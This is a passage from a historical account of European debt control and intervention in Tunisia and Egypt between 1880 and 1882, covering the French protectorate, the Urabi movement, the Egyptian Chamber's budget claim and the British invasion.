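The second line is higher because the law limited administrative spending to E£4.52 million, although the government's share was E£4.90 million. Much of the difference probably went on other old obligations, such as payments to landowners under the muqabala. The third line adds the tribute, which was not owed to bondholders but which Egypt also could not spend on itself. Another likely source of the claim is the controllers' budget for 1880, which set aside £4.24 million out of £8.56 million for creditors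 of every kind. *Modern Egypt* says that 66 per cent of the revenue was mortgaged, but its own numbers for revenue and administration give 46 per cent, so the 66 may be a misprint.

Cromer thought the settlement fair on the whole but said it left the government too little. Some members of the commission had wanted a cautious estimate of revenue and a margin for the country's needs. Others, who spoke for the bondholders, had pushed the revenue estimate up and the spending limit down. The law was a compromise between the two groups.

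The law treated Egyptian creditors much worse than foreign ones. Holders of the unified debt lost a third of their interest but kept their capital. Ordinary holders of the floating debt received 30 per cent in cash and the rest in preference stock. At the stock's market price, they lost about 8.5 per cent of their claims. The landowners who had actually paid the muqabala were owed £9.5 million, but were to share £150,000 a year for fifty years, or £7.5 million in all, without interest. Discounted at the 4 per cent that bondholders now earned, these payments were worth about £3.2 million, a third of what the state owed the landowners. Egyptians who had subscribed to the compulsory loan of 1874 got nothing, because the Commission of Inquiry had decided to treat their £1.8 million as a tax. Most had no receipts, and no foreign government represented them.

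## The French occupation of Tunisia in 1881

France invaded Tunisia alone in 1881, whereas it had acted with Britain to remove Egypt's khedive in 1879. Tunisia was paying its creditors at the time, and the three-power commission was still collecting the pledged taxes for the bondholders, so the invasion was not a response to a new default.

French governments had wanted a weak and friendly state beside Algeria since the 1830s. Between 1878 and 1881, Britain stopped opposing them and Italy began to compete with them seriously.

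### The Congress of Berlin

When the Congress of Berlin met in the summer of 1878, Britain had just obtained Cyprus from the sultan, and France wanted something in return for accepting this. The Treaty of Berlin gave France nothing in Tunisia, but the British foreign secretary, Lord Salisbury, told the French delegate, William Waddington, that Britain had no special interests there and did not distrust France's growing influence. Bismarck told Waddington that Tunisia was ripe for the taking. Lutsky explains that Bismarck hoped a colonial venture would distract France from Alsace and Lorraine, which Germany had annexed in 1871, and would turn Italy against France.

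Lewis notes in *Geographies of Power* that historians generally agree these talks helped open the way for France, but disagree about how openly Britain endorsed the idea. When Théodore Roustan, the French consul-general in Tunis, told the bey that Britain had offered his country to France, London flatly denied it. The denial may have been literally true, since Britain could decline to object without offering anything. The difference mattered little to the bey, because British opposition had helped him defeat the French plan of 1868.

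Lutsky adds that Britain gave up Tunisia in return for Egypt as well as Cyprus. The timing fits Cyprus better, because in 1878 Britain was sharing control of Egypt's finances with France, and it did not invade Egypt until 1882.

France did not use its opportunity at once. Waddington said that France had no plan to annex Tunisia but would not tolerate another European power there. French ministers were also wary of a quarrel with Italy. For the next three years the two countries competed mainly through private companies.

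### Companies with governments behind them

A railway or an estate in Tunisia could bring political influence as well as profit. Once a Frenchman owned it, his consul could treat a dispute over it as an injury to France. Governments were therefore willing to back investments that private investors might have avoided. In March 1877, for example, the French state guaranteed a French company a 6 per cent return on the cost of its railway from Tunis towards Algeria, with French taxpayers covering any shortfall.

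Broadley's *The last Punic war* gives the most detailed account of this competition. Broadley, a British barrister who reported from Tunis for The Times, was openly hostile to Roustan and drafted one of the bey's protests against the invasion. But he was often in the palace, and he prints many of the documents.

According to Broadley, Roustan secretly offered the bey a draft agreement in 1878. Under its terms, the bey would declare the sultan's firman of 1871 void, allow a French railway and port at Bizerta, and transfer Tunisia's public debt to a group of French investors, who would pay the coupon. Leblant, the French financial member of the commission, opposed the commercial terms, and Paris recalled him. The bey refused to sign. If Broadley is right, Roustan was trying to end the three powers' control of the debt three years before the invasion.

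Later that year the bey tried to take back an estate at Sidi Tabet from the Count de Sancy, a Frenchman. The grant made the land subject to Tunisian law and required de Sancy to keep a certain number of animals there, which he had failed to do. When the bey's representatives arrived in December with the commission's new French member, a guard from the French consulate declared that the land belonged to France. In January 1879 Roustan delivered an ultimatum and a French squadron appeared off the coast. Mustapha ben Ismail, the prime minister, had to apologise at the consulate in front of a crowd, and de Sancy kept the estate.

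### The Tunis railway

A British company owned the short railway between Tunis and its port, La Goulette. Its shareholders had paid £40,000 for the line. In 1880 a French bidder named Géry agreed to buy it for £105,000, while the Italian firm Rubattino was also negotiating for it. The sale needed approval from a London court, and the judge cancelled Géry's contract and ordered an auction. Rubattino won the auction that July with a bid of £165,000.

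The price was 57 per cent higher than in Géry's contract and more than four times what the shareholders had paid. Broadley says that Rubattino had a guarantee from the Italian government, whereas Géry could not bid above his company's limit. Italy was paying for a strategic position as well as a railway, because France's line from the interior ended at Tunis and its trains needed a route to the sea.

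Roustan had written to the bey forbidding him to transfer the line to the Italians, whatever happened at the auction. After the sale he demanded a concession for a French railway from Tunis to Rades, also on the coast, and gave the bey 24 hours to reply. The bey refused. But by the end of August Roustan had obtained concessions for railways to Bizerta and Sousse and for a harbour at Tunis, which would have taken most of the traffic from the Italian line.

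In December Léon Renaud, a member of the French parliament, asked for a bank with the sole right to issue notes against its loans in Tunisia. The Tunisian government was to guarantee it against loss. The bey answered by handing him copies of the protests that the French consul and his colleagues had made in 1873 against a much more modest British bank.

### The Enfida estate

The dispute over the Enfida also involved Britain. This estate on the road from Tunis to Sousse covered between 80,000 and 120,000 hectares and had about 18,000 inhabitants. The bey had given it to Khayr al-Din, who decided to sell it after he left for Constantinople. In July 1880 he completed the sale to the Société Marseillaise, a French finance company. The Spectator put the price at £100,000, or about £1 a hectare.

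Under Islamic law as Tunisian courts applied it, a neighbour could take over a sale of land by paying the agreed price. Khayr al-Din and the company tried to prevent this by having him keep a strip one metre wide around the whole estate, so that he would be the company's only neighbour. Joseph Levy, a British subject with land nearby, claimed the right anyway. According to Broadley, Levy owned gardens inside the estate, which made the strip useless.

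The French side gave a different account. An article in Le Figaro of March 1881, reprinted in entreprises-coloniales.fr's *Société agricole et immobilière franco-africaine (Enfida)* (2014), described Levy as a front for Tunisian courtiers and Italian investors. It said he had neither adjoining land nor the money to pay. The article summarised the company's case, so it is as partisan as Broadley's account. A court could have settled the matter by examining Levy's deeds and asking him to produce the purchase money.

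The two governments could not agree on which court should hear the case. On 12 January 1881 the Tunisian authorities put Levy in possession. The next day officials from the French consulate forcibly removed his agents, according to a question to the British government in Hansard's *Tunis the Enfida case*. France sent warships, Britain sent two of its own, and both withdrew their ships. According to Hansard, in February Lord Granville, the new British foreign secretary, told the Lords both governments agreed that "political influence ought not to be used". France later refused to leave the case to the Tunisian courts because it expected them to favour Levy.

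The invasion decided the dispute over jurisdiction. According to Hansard, Sir Charles Dilke told the Commons in June that soon after the invasion the bey had forbidden the court that had supported Levy to hear the case. In December armed men evicted Levy.

### The border raids and the invasion

By the beginning of 1881 Italy seemed to be gaining ground. In January the king of Italy received a Tunisian prince at Palermo and promised him support. Rubattino then revived an old concession for a railway to Hammam-Lif, on the route of the French line to Sousse, and the Italian consul persuaded the bey to suspend the French construction work. Broadley, who usually took the bey's side against France, thought the Italians entirely in the wrong here and called the quarrel the last straw.

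On 31 January, according to Broadley, Roustan warned the bey that the sultan planned to replace him with Khayr al-Din, and offered him French protection. The bey declined.

At the end of March fighting broke out on the Algerian border between Algerian tribesmen and the Khmir, a Tunisian mountain people. The bey described the incident as ordinary theft and feuding by both sides. He sent officials with cavalry to restore order, but on 7 April France told him that its army would cross the border. He refused consent, promised to punish any offenders himself, and appealed to the sultan and the European powers. About a week later he sent several thousand soldiers to the border under his brother Ali to show that he could keep order there.

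Broadley suggests that two of Roustan's contacts arranged the fighting, but he offers no proof and admits that nobody knew what had happened. He has stronger evidence that the raids were a pretext, since Roustan had offered the bey a protectorate two months before them and French troops later occupied towns far from the Khmir. Lewis also treats the raids as a pretext. But the French were genuinely concerned about Algeria, because Algerian rebels had used Tunisia as a base since the middle of the century.

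The French foreign minister assured other governments that the expedition would only punish the border tribes and did not threaten the bey's independence. Granville believed him and advised the bey to cooperate. In late April about 28,000 French soldiers entered Tunisia. Another 8,000 landed at Bizerta, on the north coast, and General Jules Bréart led part of this force towards the capital. The bey ordered his subjects not to resist.

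### The Treaty of Bardo

On the afternoon of 12 May Bréart and Roustan brought a finished treaty to the bey's palace at Bardo, outside Tunis. French guns were visible from the upper windows. An interpreter translated the text aloud, since the bey knew no French. Bréart refused to give him a written Arabic version or a day to consider the treaty, and demanded an answer by eight that evening.

The sultan had just telegraphed the bey an order not to sign, but Roustan told the bey that somebody else would sign if he did not. According to Broadley, the bey's younger brother Taib was already waiting in his coach to take the throne. All the bey's councillors except al-Arabi Zarrouk, who headed the Tunis municipality, voted to accept. The bey signed, then telegraphed Constantinople that he had acted under compulsion.

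The treaty allowed the French army to occupy any place it thought necessary for keeping order on the borders and the coast. The occupation would end when French and Tunisian commanders agreed that the local administration could keep order, so France could prolong it by withholding its agreement. The bey could no longer make international agreements without France's approval. French diplomats would represent Tunisians abroad, and a French minister resident in Tunis would supervise how the treaty was carried out. Roustan got this post, and a decree of 8 June made him the only intermediary between the bey and foreign representatives.

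In return, France promised to protect the bey and his dynasty. He kept his ministers, his courts and his power to make domestic laws. France also guaranteed Tunisia's existing treaties with other European states, and the two governments were to decide together later how to secure the public debt. These promises gave the other powers less reason to object, but they left the capitulations and the commission in place.

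Lewis gives several reasons why France did not annex Tunisia outright. Annexation had proved expensive in Algeria, France needed the other powers to accept the result, and French politicians who still resented the loss of Alsace and Lorraine could hardly defend annexation as a principle.

### The revolt

The bey had signed away control of his foreign policy, but he could not make people in the interior accept French soldiers. In June a revolt began in the south. French ships bombarded Sfax for about ten days before troops captured it in mid-July. The French took the holy city of Kairouan in October without a battle, and Gafsa and Gabes in November. They needed many more men for these campaigns than for the march on Tunis.

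The revolt had no single political organisation. Lutsky emphasises the role of a religious brotherhood, whereas Snoussi (2025) argues that historians have neglected the political and diplomatic work of the commander Ali bin Khalifa al-Nafati and of al-Arabi Zarrouk, who had opposed the treaty.

Critics in France accused the prime minister, Jules Ferry, of wasting soldiers on Africa while Germany held French territory. Members of parliament also objected that France alone would have to guarantee Tunisia's debt. Ferry resigned that autumn.

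### The charge that speculators wanted the war

Henri Rochefort, a radical newspaper editor, accused Roustan of starting the war for money. In December 1881, The Spectator's *News of the Week* reported his claim that Roustan and important men in Paris had used threats of war to push down the price of Tunisian bonds, bought them cheaply, and then raised the price through French intervention.

Such a scheme could have worked. Suppose a speculator bought a 500-franc bond with a 25-franc coupon for 300 francs, a yield of 8.3 per cent. If France then guaranteed the debt and investors accepted 5 per cent, the bond would be worth 500 francs. The speculator would make 200 francs, two-thirds of what he had paid, without any improvement in Tunisia's finances.

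Roustan sued Rochefort for libel. Waddington and another former foreign minister testified that Roustan was honest and still poor, but they were not neutral, since both had been responsible for the policy he carried out. Other witnesses showed that Roustan was close to the family of Elias Musalli, a Tunisian official, and that the Musallis had used the friendship to make money. In one letter in evidence, Musalli's wife complained that a bribe had gone to her husband instead of her. After three days the jury acquitted Rochefort.

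The Spectator took the verdict to mean that the jury believed in a financial motive for the expedition, though it thought Roustan himself was probably not corrupt. The fall and later rise in Tunisian bond prices do not show that anyone planned them, because a threat of war would lower prices and French control would raise them whatever France's motives were. In The Spectator's account, the evidence at the trial was about the sale of favours, not about who had bought bonds.

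The companies with concessions had a clearer motive than the bondholders, who were already receiving their interest. Broadley says businessmen with interests in Tunisia paid a large part of the French press to support their cause. He also says Ferry decided on the expedition partly to avoid hostile questions in parliament from Renaud, the man whose bank the bey had rejected. The companies gained quickly from the treaty. Within a month the bey's government had dismissed the Italian claim to the Hammam-Lif railway, which the French financial paper Le Capitaliste called one of the fruits of the expedition.

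Rivalry with Italy explains the timing of the invasion better than speculation does. Speculators could have profited from an invasion in 1878 as easily as in 1881, but French ministers held back until Italy had bought the railway with state support and begun to obstruct French projects. The same rivalry made the companies important to the French government, which had promised before the crisis began to cover one railway's losses. Some of the investments also turned out badly. In 1889 the company that owned the Enfida reported a loss on the estate, and it later halved its capital.

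### How France removed the other powers

The Treaty of Bardo left France responsible for Tunisia without giving it full control. Britain and Italy still had seats on the financial commission, and their consuls still judged their own subjects. Paul Cambon, who replaced Roustan in 1882, set out to end both arrangements.

The old bey died in October 1882, and his brother Ali succeeded him. On 8 June 1883 Ali signed the Convention of La Marsa, the first of these agreements to use the word "protectorate". In it he agreed to carry out any administrative, judicial and financial reforms that France considered useful. An earlier draft had given these powers to France directly, but the French parliament would not ratify it. The new wording kept up the appearance that the bey governed. Lutsky reports that the bey received 1.25 million francs a year for his family, court and government.

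The Convention of La Marsa also fixed the long-term debt at 125 million francs and the floating debt at 17 million, a total of 142 million (£5.7 million). Creditors had accepted the same 125 million in 1870, so on these figures thirteen years of financial control had not reduced the debt.

France guaranteed a new Tunisian loan at 4 per cent, which paid off the old 5 per cent bonds. The creditors no longer needed the commission to collect taxes for them, and Britain and Italy no longer had a reason to belong to it. The French parliament approved the convention in April 1884, the exchange of bonds took place over the summer, and the commission closed in October. The French guarantee let Tunisia borrow far more cheaply, and it converted its debt twice more, to 3.5 per cent at the end of the 1880s and to 3 per cent in 1892.

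The consular courts were harder to remove. In 1881 Tunisia had about 11,200 Italian residents and 7,000 British subjects, most of them Maltese, but only 700 French residents. As long as each consul judged his own nationals, France had authority over very few of the Europeans in its protectorate. In November 1883 Cambon wrote to his wife that France would be "backed into a corner" if the capitulations survived.

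France first passed a law in March 1883 establishing French courts in Tunisia to replace the consular courts. In May the bey gave them jurisdiction over the nationals of any state that closed its consular court. Cambon's government then negotiated with each state in turn. Several wanted compensation for property their subjects had lost in the invasion and the revolt.

Italy got the best terms. In January 1884 it agreed to suspend its court rather than abolish it. Italian defendants could ask for a jury pool that was half Italian, and French judges would apply Italian law to Italians in matters such as marriage and inheritance. In a secret clause, France also promised not to execute Italians. About ten years later, three members of the Sicilian mafia committed a double murder in Tunisia, and the French president had to spare their lives. The day it sentenced the Sicilians, the court also sentenced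 two Tunisians to death for crimes that the court's president considered less serious.

A French decree of November 1884 gave the French resident the power to approve and carry out the bey's decrees, and French civil controllers began to supervise local governors. Lewis argues that imperial rivalry still continued inside the new legal system. French judges had to enforce other countries' laws, and people in Tunisia soon learned to use this. In 1896 a Maltese widow whose husband had disinherited her sued his parents in the French court, which applied Maltese law and gave her a quarter of the estate.

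Foreign governments also kept their protégés, Tunisian Muslims and Jews who enjoyed the legal status of Europeans. France could not close the list until 1898. Italy recognised the protectorate only in 1896, in return for the right of Italians to settle, buy property and run their own schools. Italian residents outnumbered French ones until 1931.

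## Egypt's budget dispute and the British invasion of 1882

Egypt, like Tunisia, was paying its creditors when a European army invaded it. Bondholders had received a steady 4 per cent since the Law of Liquidation. According to Hansard, the MP Villiers-Stuart told the Commons that European control had raised the price of their bonds from 28 to 82. The dispute that led to the invasion was over the rest of Egypt's revenue, about E£4.9 million a year, which the law left to the government. In January 1882 an Egyptian assembly claimed the right to vote on how the government spent this money. Britain and France rejected the claim, and in September a British army occupied Cairo.

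### Who had lost from financial control

The reforms of 1880 helped the peasants, who now paid lower taxes on fixed dates. Villiers-Stuart had seen men flogged almost daily in 1850, mostly over taxes, but saw no floggings when he returned in the winter of 1881–82. The groups hurt by the reforms were smaller but had more power to resist.

Army officers had already brought down a ministry in February 1879, after the government put many of them on half pay. The army was still below the 18,000 men that the sultan allowed, so there were few posts. Egyptian-born officers complained that the best posts went to Turks and to Circassians, a people from the Caucasus who had long supplied Egypt with soldiers.

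Landowners had lost the tax cut they bought under the muqabala, and the Europeans who supervised the treasury wanted to tax large estates more heavily.

Egyptian officials had lost jobs to Europeans. In July 1882 J. C. M'Coan told the Commons, according to Hansard, that Egypt was spending £300,000 a year on European staff. That was about 6 per cent of what the Law of Liquidation left to the government. M'Coan was arguing for British military action, so he had no reason to exaggerate an Egyptian grievance.

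Religious scholars had less money at stake. In *La genèse de l'esprit national égyptien (1863-1882)*, Sabry (1924) traces the movement's ideas to the teacher Jamal al-Din al-Afghani and his pupil Muhammad Abduh, who were active from 1871. Opposition newspapers followed in 1877. One newspaper quoted in *Modern Egypt* called on the scholars of al-Azhar, the mosque university in Cairo, to fight religious decline, and complained that the country was "in the hands of strangers". Such arguments gave officers, landowners and clerks a common explanation for their separate losses.

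### Urabi and the revolts of 1881

Colonel Ahmed Urabi came from a peasant family and commanded a regiment in Cairo. At the start of 1881 he and two other colonels petitioned the prime minister, Riaz Pasha, about the treatment of Egyptian officers. When the government arrested the three colonels on 1 February, their soldiers freed them, and Khedive Tewfik dismissed the war minister. On 9 September Urabi led troops to the palace and demanded a new ministry, an elected assembly and an army of 18,000.

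Auckland Colvin, who had succeeded Cromer as British controller, negotiated with Urabi on the spot. According to Lutsky, Colvin offered to replace Riaz with Sherif Pasha and to refer the other two demands to the sultan, and Urabi agreed. Sherif disliked owing his post to mutineers and accepted it only if the rebellious regiments left Cairo.

Malet (1909), in *Egypt 1879-1883*, calls the September revolt an act of self-preservation by colonels who expected to be arrested, though he also recognised that it had brought a wider national movement into the open. Edward Malet was the British consul-general, and he began to write the book in earnest to answer an attack on his conduct. A colleague edited it after his death. It includes many of his letters and dispatches, written at the time of the events.

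Colvin formed a similar view when he met Urabi on 1 November. Urabi told him that Egyptians had never had security for their lives or property, and that a freed slave was freer than a freeborn Arab. He denied wanting to expel Europeans, whom he described as necessary teachers. Colvin thought him sincere but impractical. Urabi was less conciliatory in public. At a banquet in Zagazig, he attacked the employment of Europeans and mentioned the three regiments in Cairo that he could rely on.

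The landowners and the officers had not yet united. In September the notables agreed with the army that Egypt needed reform, but denied that officers had any right to petition for it. Sherif hoped to use this difference. He planned to recall the Chamber of Notables, so that civilians would speak for the country instead of soldiers. Colvin supported the plan and described the situation as an armistice.

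### What the Chamber claimed

The Chamber met on 26 December 1881, and on 2 January Sherif gave it a draft of a new Organic Law defining the Chamber's powers. Under Article 31, the Chamber could give its opinion on the budget but could not approve or reject any of it.

The delegates wanted more power, but Malet explained to London on 11 January that they claimed a vote only on the unassigned revenue, the part left to the government. They had first asked to vote on it for 1882, then dropped that request and asked for the right to do so in future years. They also wanted ministers to be responsible to the Chamber, which would have let it remove a government.

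Several compromises were possible:

| Proposal | Who would decide the unassigned budget |
|---|---|
| Sherif's draft | The ministers, after hearing the Chamber's opinion |
| The Chamber's claim | The Chamber, in future years |
| Malet's suggestion, 11 January | The Chamber, which would agree not to use the right for three years |
| Offer by Sultan Pasha, president of the Chamber, 21 January | Ministers and an equal number of delegates, with an extra vote for the prime minister |

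Sultan Pasha's offer would have come close to giving the Chamber what it wanted. For example, with seven ministers, including the prime minister, and seven delegates, the ministers would win by eight votes to seven if they stayed united but lose by the same margin if one of them changed sides. Malet reckoned that it would take two defections, but he agreed that the offer was almost the same as letting the Chamber vote the budget. The one advantage he saw was that the controllers would be in the room.

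### Why the controllers objected

The controllers' influence depended on their place in the cabinet, where they could question any expense before ministers approved it. In a memorandum of 26 December, quoted in *Modern Egypt*, Colvin pointed out that the controllers would have no such access to the Chamber. If the Chamber decided how money was spent, ministers would have little reason to listen to the controllers.

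Colvin accepted that the delegates would have to stay within the Law of Liquidation, and he did not claim that they meant to stop paying the debt. But he thought the law's terms were loose enough to let them mismanage the rest of the money. He later added that the creditors' real security was a claim on all of Egypt's revenue, not only on the assigned part. If the assigned taxes fell £300,000 short one year and the Chamber had already spent all the other revenue on the army, the government would have nothing left to make up the difference.

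This was a reasonable financial argument, but about a future risk. The same memorandum described the movement as genuinely national and not something Britain should discourage. Colvin wanted Egyptians to govern themselves in everything except the matters Britain and France had acquired control over, including the whole budget.

The legal objection to the Chamber voting on the budget was weaker. On 27 January Malet and his French colleague, Sienkiewicz, gave Sherif a memorandum based on the decrees that had created the Dual Control. Under the decree of November 1876, the finance minister and the controllers prepared the budget, the cabinet discussed it and the khedive approved it. The decree did not mention the Chamber, which already existed. In 1879 Egypt had also acknowledged that it needed British and French consent to change the controllers' functions. The two consuls concluded that the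 Chamber could not vote on the budget without the same consent.

The decrees showed that Egypt had promised to keep the controllers, but it was less clear that they prevented an Egyptian assembly from voting on a budget after the controllers had helped to prepare it. Malet himself weakened the argument that they prevented such a vote. On 20 February, after the Chamber had won the dispute, he told London that the controllers were now powerless, "yet no article of the Decree is infringed".

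### The Joint Note

Britain and France had meanwhile made a compromise harder to reach. Léon Gambetta, who became French prime minister in November 1881, wanted both governments to promise Tewfik their support. He drafted a note, and Lord Granville, the British foreign secretary, accepted it on 6 January with the reservation that it did not commit Britain to any particular action. Colvin's memorandum, which advised against thwarting the national movement, had reached the Foreign Office four days earlier.

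Malet and Sienkiewicz delivered the Joint Note on 8 January. In it, the two countries promised to guard together against "all cause of complication, internal or external" that might threaten the established order in Egypt. They also named the meeting of the Chamber as one of the events that had led them to consult each other.

Sherif told the consuls that people took the note as encouragement for the khedive to oppose reform, as an attempt to loosen Egypt's ties with the sultan, and as a threat of invasion. The French conquest of Tunisia had begun only nine months earlier. Malet complained that Egyptians now accused him of wanting to do in Cairo what Roustan had done in Tunis. He reported that the note had united the national party, the army and the Chamber against Britain and France.

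The note also changed Urabi's position on the budget. Malet wrote in a private letter that Urabi had previously sided with Sherif and had said that the delegates should not have the right to vote on it. Sherif therefore lost the support of the most powerful soldier in Egypt in the middle of his dispute with the Chamber.

Malet told his mother that he had warned London about the note, but his warnings were less clear than he remembered. According to *Modern Egypt*, he telegraphed on 27 December that he saw no objection to Gambetta's proposal. Three days later he asked London to wait for Colvin's memorandum and not to encourage Tewfik to keep his distance from the Chamber.

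Granville soon wanted to send an explanation that would calm the Egyptians, but Gambetta refused. Gambetta's ally Joseph Reinach later defended him, arguing that the Chamber was a sham and that early firmness would have prevented a war. But the note contained no plan for using force, and the two governments had not agreed on what they would do if its threat failed. Gambetta was prepared for a joint occupation by Britain and France, while Granville disliked any occupation and thought a Turkish one the least bad.

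### The fall of Sherif

On 20 January Malet wrote that "armed intervention will become a necessity if we adhere to the refusal" to let the Chamber vote the budget. He did not recommend giving way, because he regarded the Chamber's claim to this power as part of a complete revolution, but suggested that the powers guarantee Egypt a constitution compatible with its international obligations. Three days later he told Granville privately that he felt "a repugnance to a war engaged on behalf of bondholders", especially one that would crush a Muslim country's first attempt at parliamentary government.

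Neither side gave way. A telegram from Cairo dated 31 January, preserved in Papers Past's *Egypt*, reported that Urabi had visited the president of the Chamber. The delegates had been moving towards a joint vote with the ministers, and Urabi pressed them to return to their original claim. The telegram wrongly calls him minister of war, when he was still under-secretary, so its details may be unreliable. If it is right, the army, as well as the two powers, helped to prevent a compromise.

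On 1 February Sherif asked the Chamber to propose terms for negotiation with Britain and France. The delegates answered that foreign powers had no say in the matter. The next day they asked Tewfik to change his ministers. He asked which law gave them that right, and they could not name one. He gave in anyway because, as he told Malet, he had no force to resist them. Mahmud Sami, an ally of Urabi, became prime minister on 5 February, and Urabi became minister of war.

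The controllers reported that Sherif fell only because he would not disregard British and French opposition to the Chamber's claim. Sherif, who a month earlier had been the minister most likely to keep the civilians and the soldiers apart, now told Malet that Turkish troops were the only solution.

### From February to the riot

Britain did not invade immediately. The new ministry promised to respect the public debt and all of Egypt's international obligations, and on 13 February Malet described the country as perfectly quiet. Granville asked him whether the controllers were exaggerating the powers they needed. Malet thought they needed those powers if they were to remain responsible for the finances.

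The army benefited quickly. Sherif's budget for 1882 had already raised military spending by E£154,000 to E£522,000, and the war ministry had wanted another E£126,000, which the controllers refused. The two sums total E£280,000, or about £287,000. On 20 February Malet reported that army spending had risen by £290,000, apparently since the mutiny of February 1881. The new ministry therefore seems to have given the army almost exactly the increase the controllers had refused. By this measure spending had risen by nearly 80 per cent, which fits Malet's later statement, reported by The Spectator in August 1882, that Urabi had almost doubled it.

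The government also promoted more than 500 officers. In April it arrested about thirty others, most of them Circassians, for plotting to murder Urabi. Malet thought the plot was little more than threats by men who had missed promotion. Tewfik softened their sentences, which brought him into open conflict with his ministers.

In May British and French warships arrived at Alexandria, and the two consuls demanded that Urabi leave Egypt for a time. The ministers resigned, but Tewfik had to reinstate Urabi within days. Wilfrid Blunt, an English poet and former diplomat who had befriended the nationalists, accused the consuls of dictating the first demand for Urabi's removal. Malet replied that Sultan Pasha, the president of the Chamber, had made it of his own accord. Sultan Pasha had led the Chamber's claim to vote on the budget, but by then he had turned against the army.

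Blunt's advice had probably helped to keep the delegates and the army together earlier. A traveller saw a telegram in which Blunt warned the delegates that Europe would annex them if they separated from the army. In *Secret History of the English Occupation of Egypt* (1907), Blunt blames the war on "financial intrigue and political weakness". Like Malet, he was defending his own part in the affair, although he had checked his account of events in Egypt with Muhammad Abduh.

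On 11 June a riot in Alexandria killed about fifty Europeans and many Egyptians. British ministers suspected Urabi of arranging it. Dilke told the Commons so before producing any evidence, and in August Gladstone claimed only "reasonable suspicion". A conference of the powers met in Constantinople on 23 June, but the sultan would not send troops on terms Britain could accept.

### The bombardment and the vote of £2.3 million

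The British admiral at Alexandria, Beauchamp Seymour, demanded that the Egyptians stop strengthening their shore batteries. France refused to take part in an attack and withdrew its ships. On 11 July the British fleet bombarded the forts. The Egyptian army left the next day, and fire destroyed much of the city. Tewfik put himself under British protection and dismissed Urabi, who continued to command the army from the interior.

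Until then Urabi had been the khedive's lawful minister of war. Gladstone acknowledged that Urabi and his colleagues were the de facto government of Egypt at the time of the bombardment, and said they became rebels only once Tewfik had separated from them. The British attack therefore helped create the rebellion that the British army then put down.

On 24 July Gladstone asked the Commons for £2.3 million, to be raised through a higher income tax, to strengthen British forces in the Mediterranean. This was about a year's interest on Egypt's entire unified debt (4 per cent of £59 million, or £2.36 million).

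M'Coan defended the vote by listing Britain's interests in Egypt in order of importance. He put the Suez Canal first. Four-fifths of its traffic was British, and the shares Disraeli had bought for £4 million were by then worth about £9 million. British trade with Egypt, worth £13 million a year, came second. He called the bondholders a "subordinate, but still important, interest".

Gladstone had also played down the bonds. According to Hansard, when an MP asked on 29 June whether Britain would use force to save British bondholders from losses, Gladstone answered "No". But on 16 June he had included foreign bondholders among those whose established rights Britain meant to maintain in Egypt.

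At the end of July the French parliament refused to pay for even a limited expedition to guard the canal. The government of Charles de Freycinet, who had succeeded Gambetta, then fell. Italy also declined to join. *Modern Egypt* defends the British decision to go on alone by arguing that Britain could not have allowed any other power's troops to occupy Egypt.

### Lawson and Gladstone

On 16 August, while the army was on its way, Sir Wilfrid Lawson, a Liberal like Gladstone, asked the Commons to try one more offer. He wanted the government to ask Urabi's side whether it would lay down its arms in return for the right to vote the budget. He doubted that there would have been a war without the bondholders.

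Lawson traced the trouble to January. He read aloud Malet's dispatches, including the prediction of armed intervention, and the controllers' report on why Sherif had fallen. He disputed that any international agreement blocked the Chamber's claim. If one did, he said, Britain should have worked to end it instead of using it to deny Egyptians self-government.

Gladstone replied that "the right to vote implies a right to withhold the vote". He argued that an assembly that could withhold the budget could also withhold what Egypt owed under international agreements, which Britain could not accept. Sir George Campbell, who had seconded Lawson, called out "No".

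Campbell was right about what the Chamber had claimed. The delegates had asked to vote only on the unassigned revenue, so a refusal would not have stopped the money that went to the Caisse. Gladstone spoke as if they had claimed a vote on the whole budget, although Malet's dispatch of 11 January had explained the difference. Colvin's argument that unassigned revenue was a reserve for the creditors would have supported Gladstone's case better, but he did not use it.

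Gladstone's government was also vague about which international engagements it meant. According to Hansard, Lawson asked for the names and dates of the documents on 8 August, and Dilke refused to give them. At the end of the debate on 16 August, Dilke said that Gladstone had been referring to the Law of Liquidation. That law was weaker support for the Chamber's opponents than the decrees on the Dual Control, which Malet and Sienkiewicz had cited in January. Dilke added that the war was not based on international engagements at all.

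Gladstone's other defence was that Britain had not been free to compromise. It was bound to act with France, he said, and France would not accept a vote by the Chamber. Breaking with France might have divided Europe and led to a much larger war.

The correspondence from January supports him. Granville's first instruction, on 11 January, was that Britain did not want to exclude the Chamber from the budget totally or permanently. Gambetta objected strongly to giving it any role in the budget, and by 16 January Granville had told Malet to join the French in opposing the Chamber's claim.

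But Gambetta lost office on 31 January, two days before the Chamber demanded Sherif's removal. Freycinet was firmly against sending troops, and in late March Malet gathered that the French would excuse almost anything to avoid intervening. Yet on 17 March Granville sent the other powers a circular that again objected to the Chamber's control of the budget. The French had agreed to the circular, but nothing in Malet's papers suggests that they forced it on Granville. In July Britain showed that it could act without France. The alliance explains why Britain refused a compromise in January, but not why it still opposed the Chamber's budget powers in March.

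Lawson's case had gaps too. The bombardment came five months after the Chamber took the right to vote the budget, and in that time the army's promotions, the arrests, the demand for Urabi's exile and the riot all made the crisis worse. The refusal to grant the Chamber that right contributed to the war mainly by bringing down Sherif and putting the soldiers in office. The Joint Note also contributed to Sherif's fall, because it had already turned Urabi against him.

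His offer would also have come too late. As Gladstone pointed out, the claim had come from the Chamber, not the army, and Sultan Pasha and Sherif now opposed Urabi. A promise about the budget might have satisfied the landowners in January, but by August the soldiers were fighting for their survival.

Gladstone's denial that Urabi had national support was less convincing, because Colvin and Malet, his government's main informants in Cairo, had both reported a national movement months before. Gladstone also argued that Egypt had been a province for centuries, not a nation, and that Egyptians could gain self-government only gradually. This was a reason to refuse the Chamber's claim regardless of its effect on the debt. The Commons rejected Lawson's proposal.

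### Tel el-Kebir

Later in August the British seized the Suez Canal and landed at Ismailia, halfway along it, where the route to Cairo was shorter than from Alexandria. At dawn on 13 September General Garnet Wolseley attacked the Egyptian trenches at Tel el-Kebir and broke through in about an hour. His cavalry reached Cairo the next day, and Urabi surrendered.

Britain committed about 40,000 British and Indian troops to the war, of whom fewer than a hundred were killed. British estimates of the Egyptian dead and wounded range from 2,000 to 4,000.

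The victors then had to decide what a new Egyptian army should cost. Sir Henry Drummond Wolff asked whether the estimate would stand whatever the Chamber of Notables decided. According to Hansard, Dilke told the Commons on 31 October that the estimate was the amount the Commission of Liquidation had set in 1880.

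## British rule of Egypt through its finances after 1882

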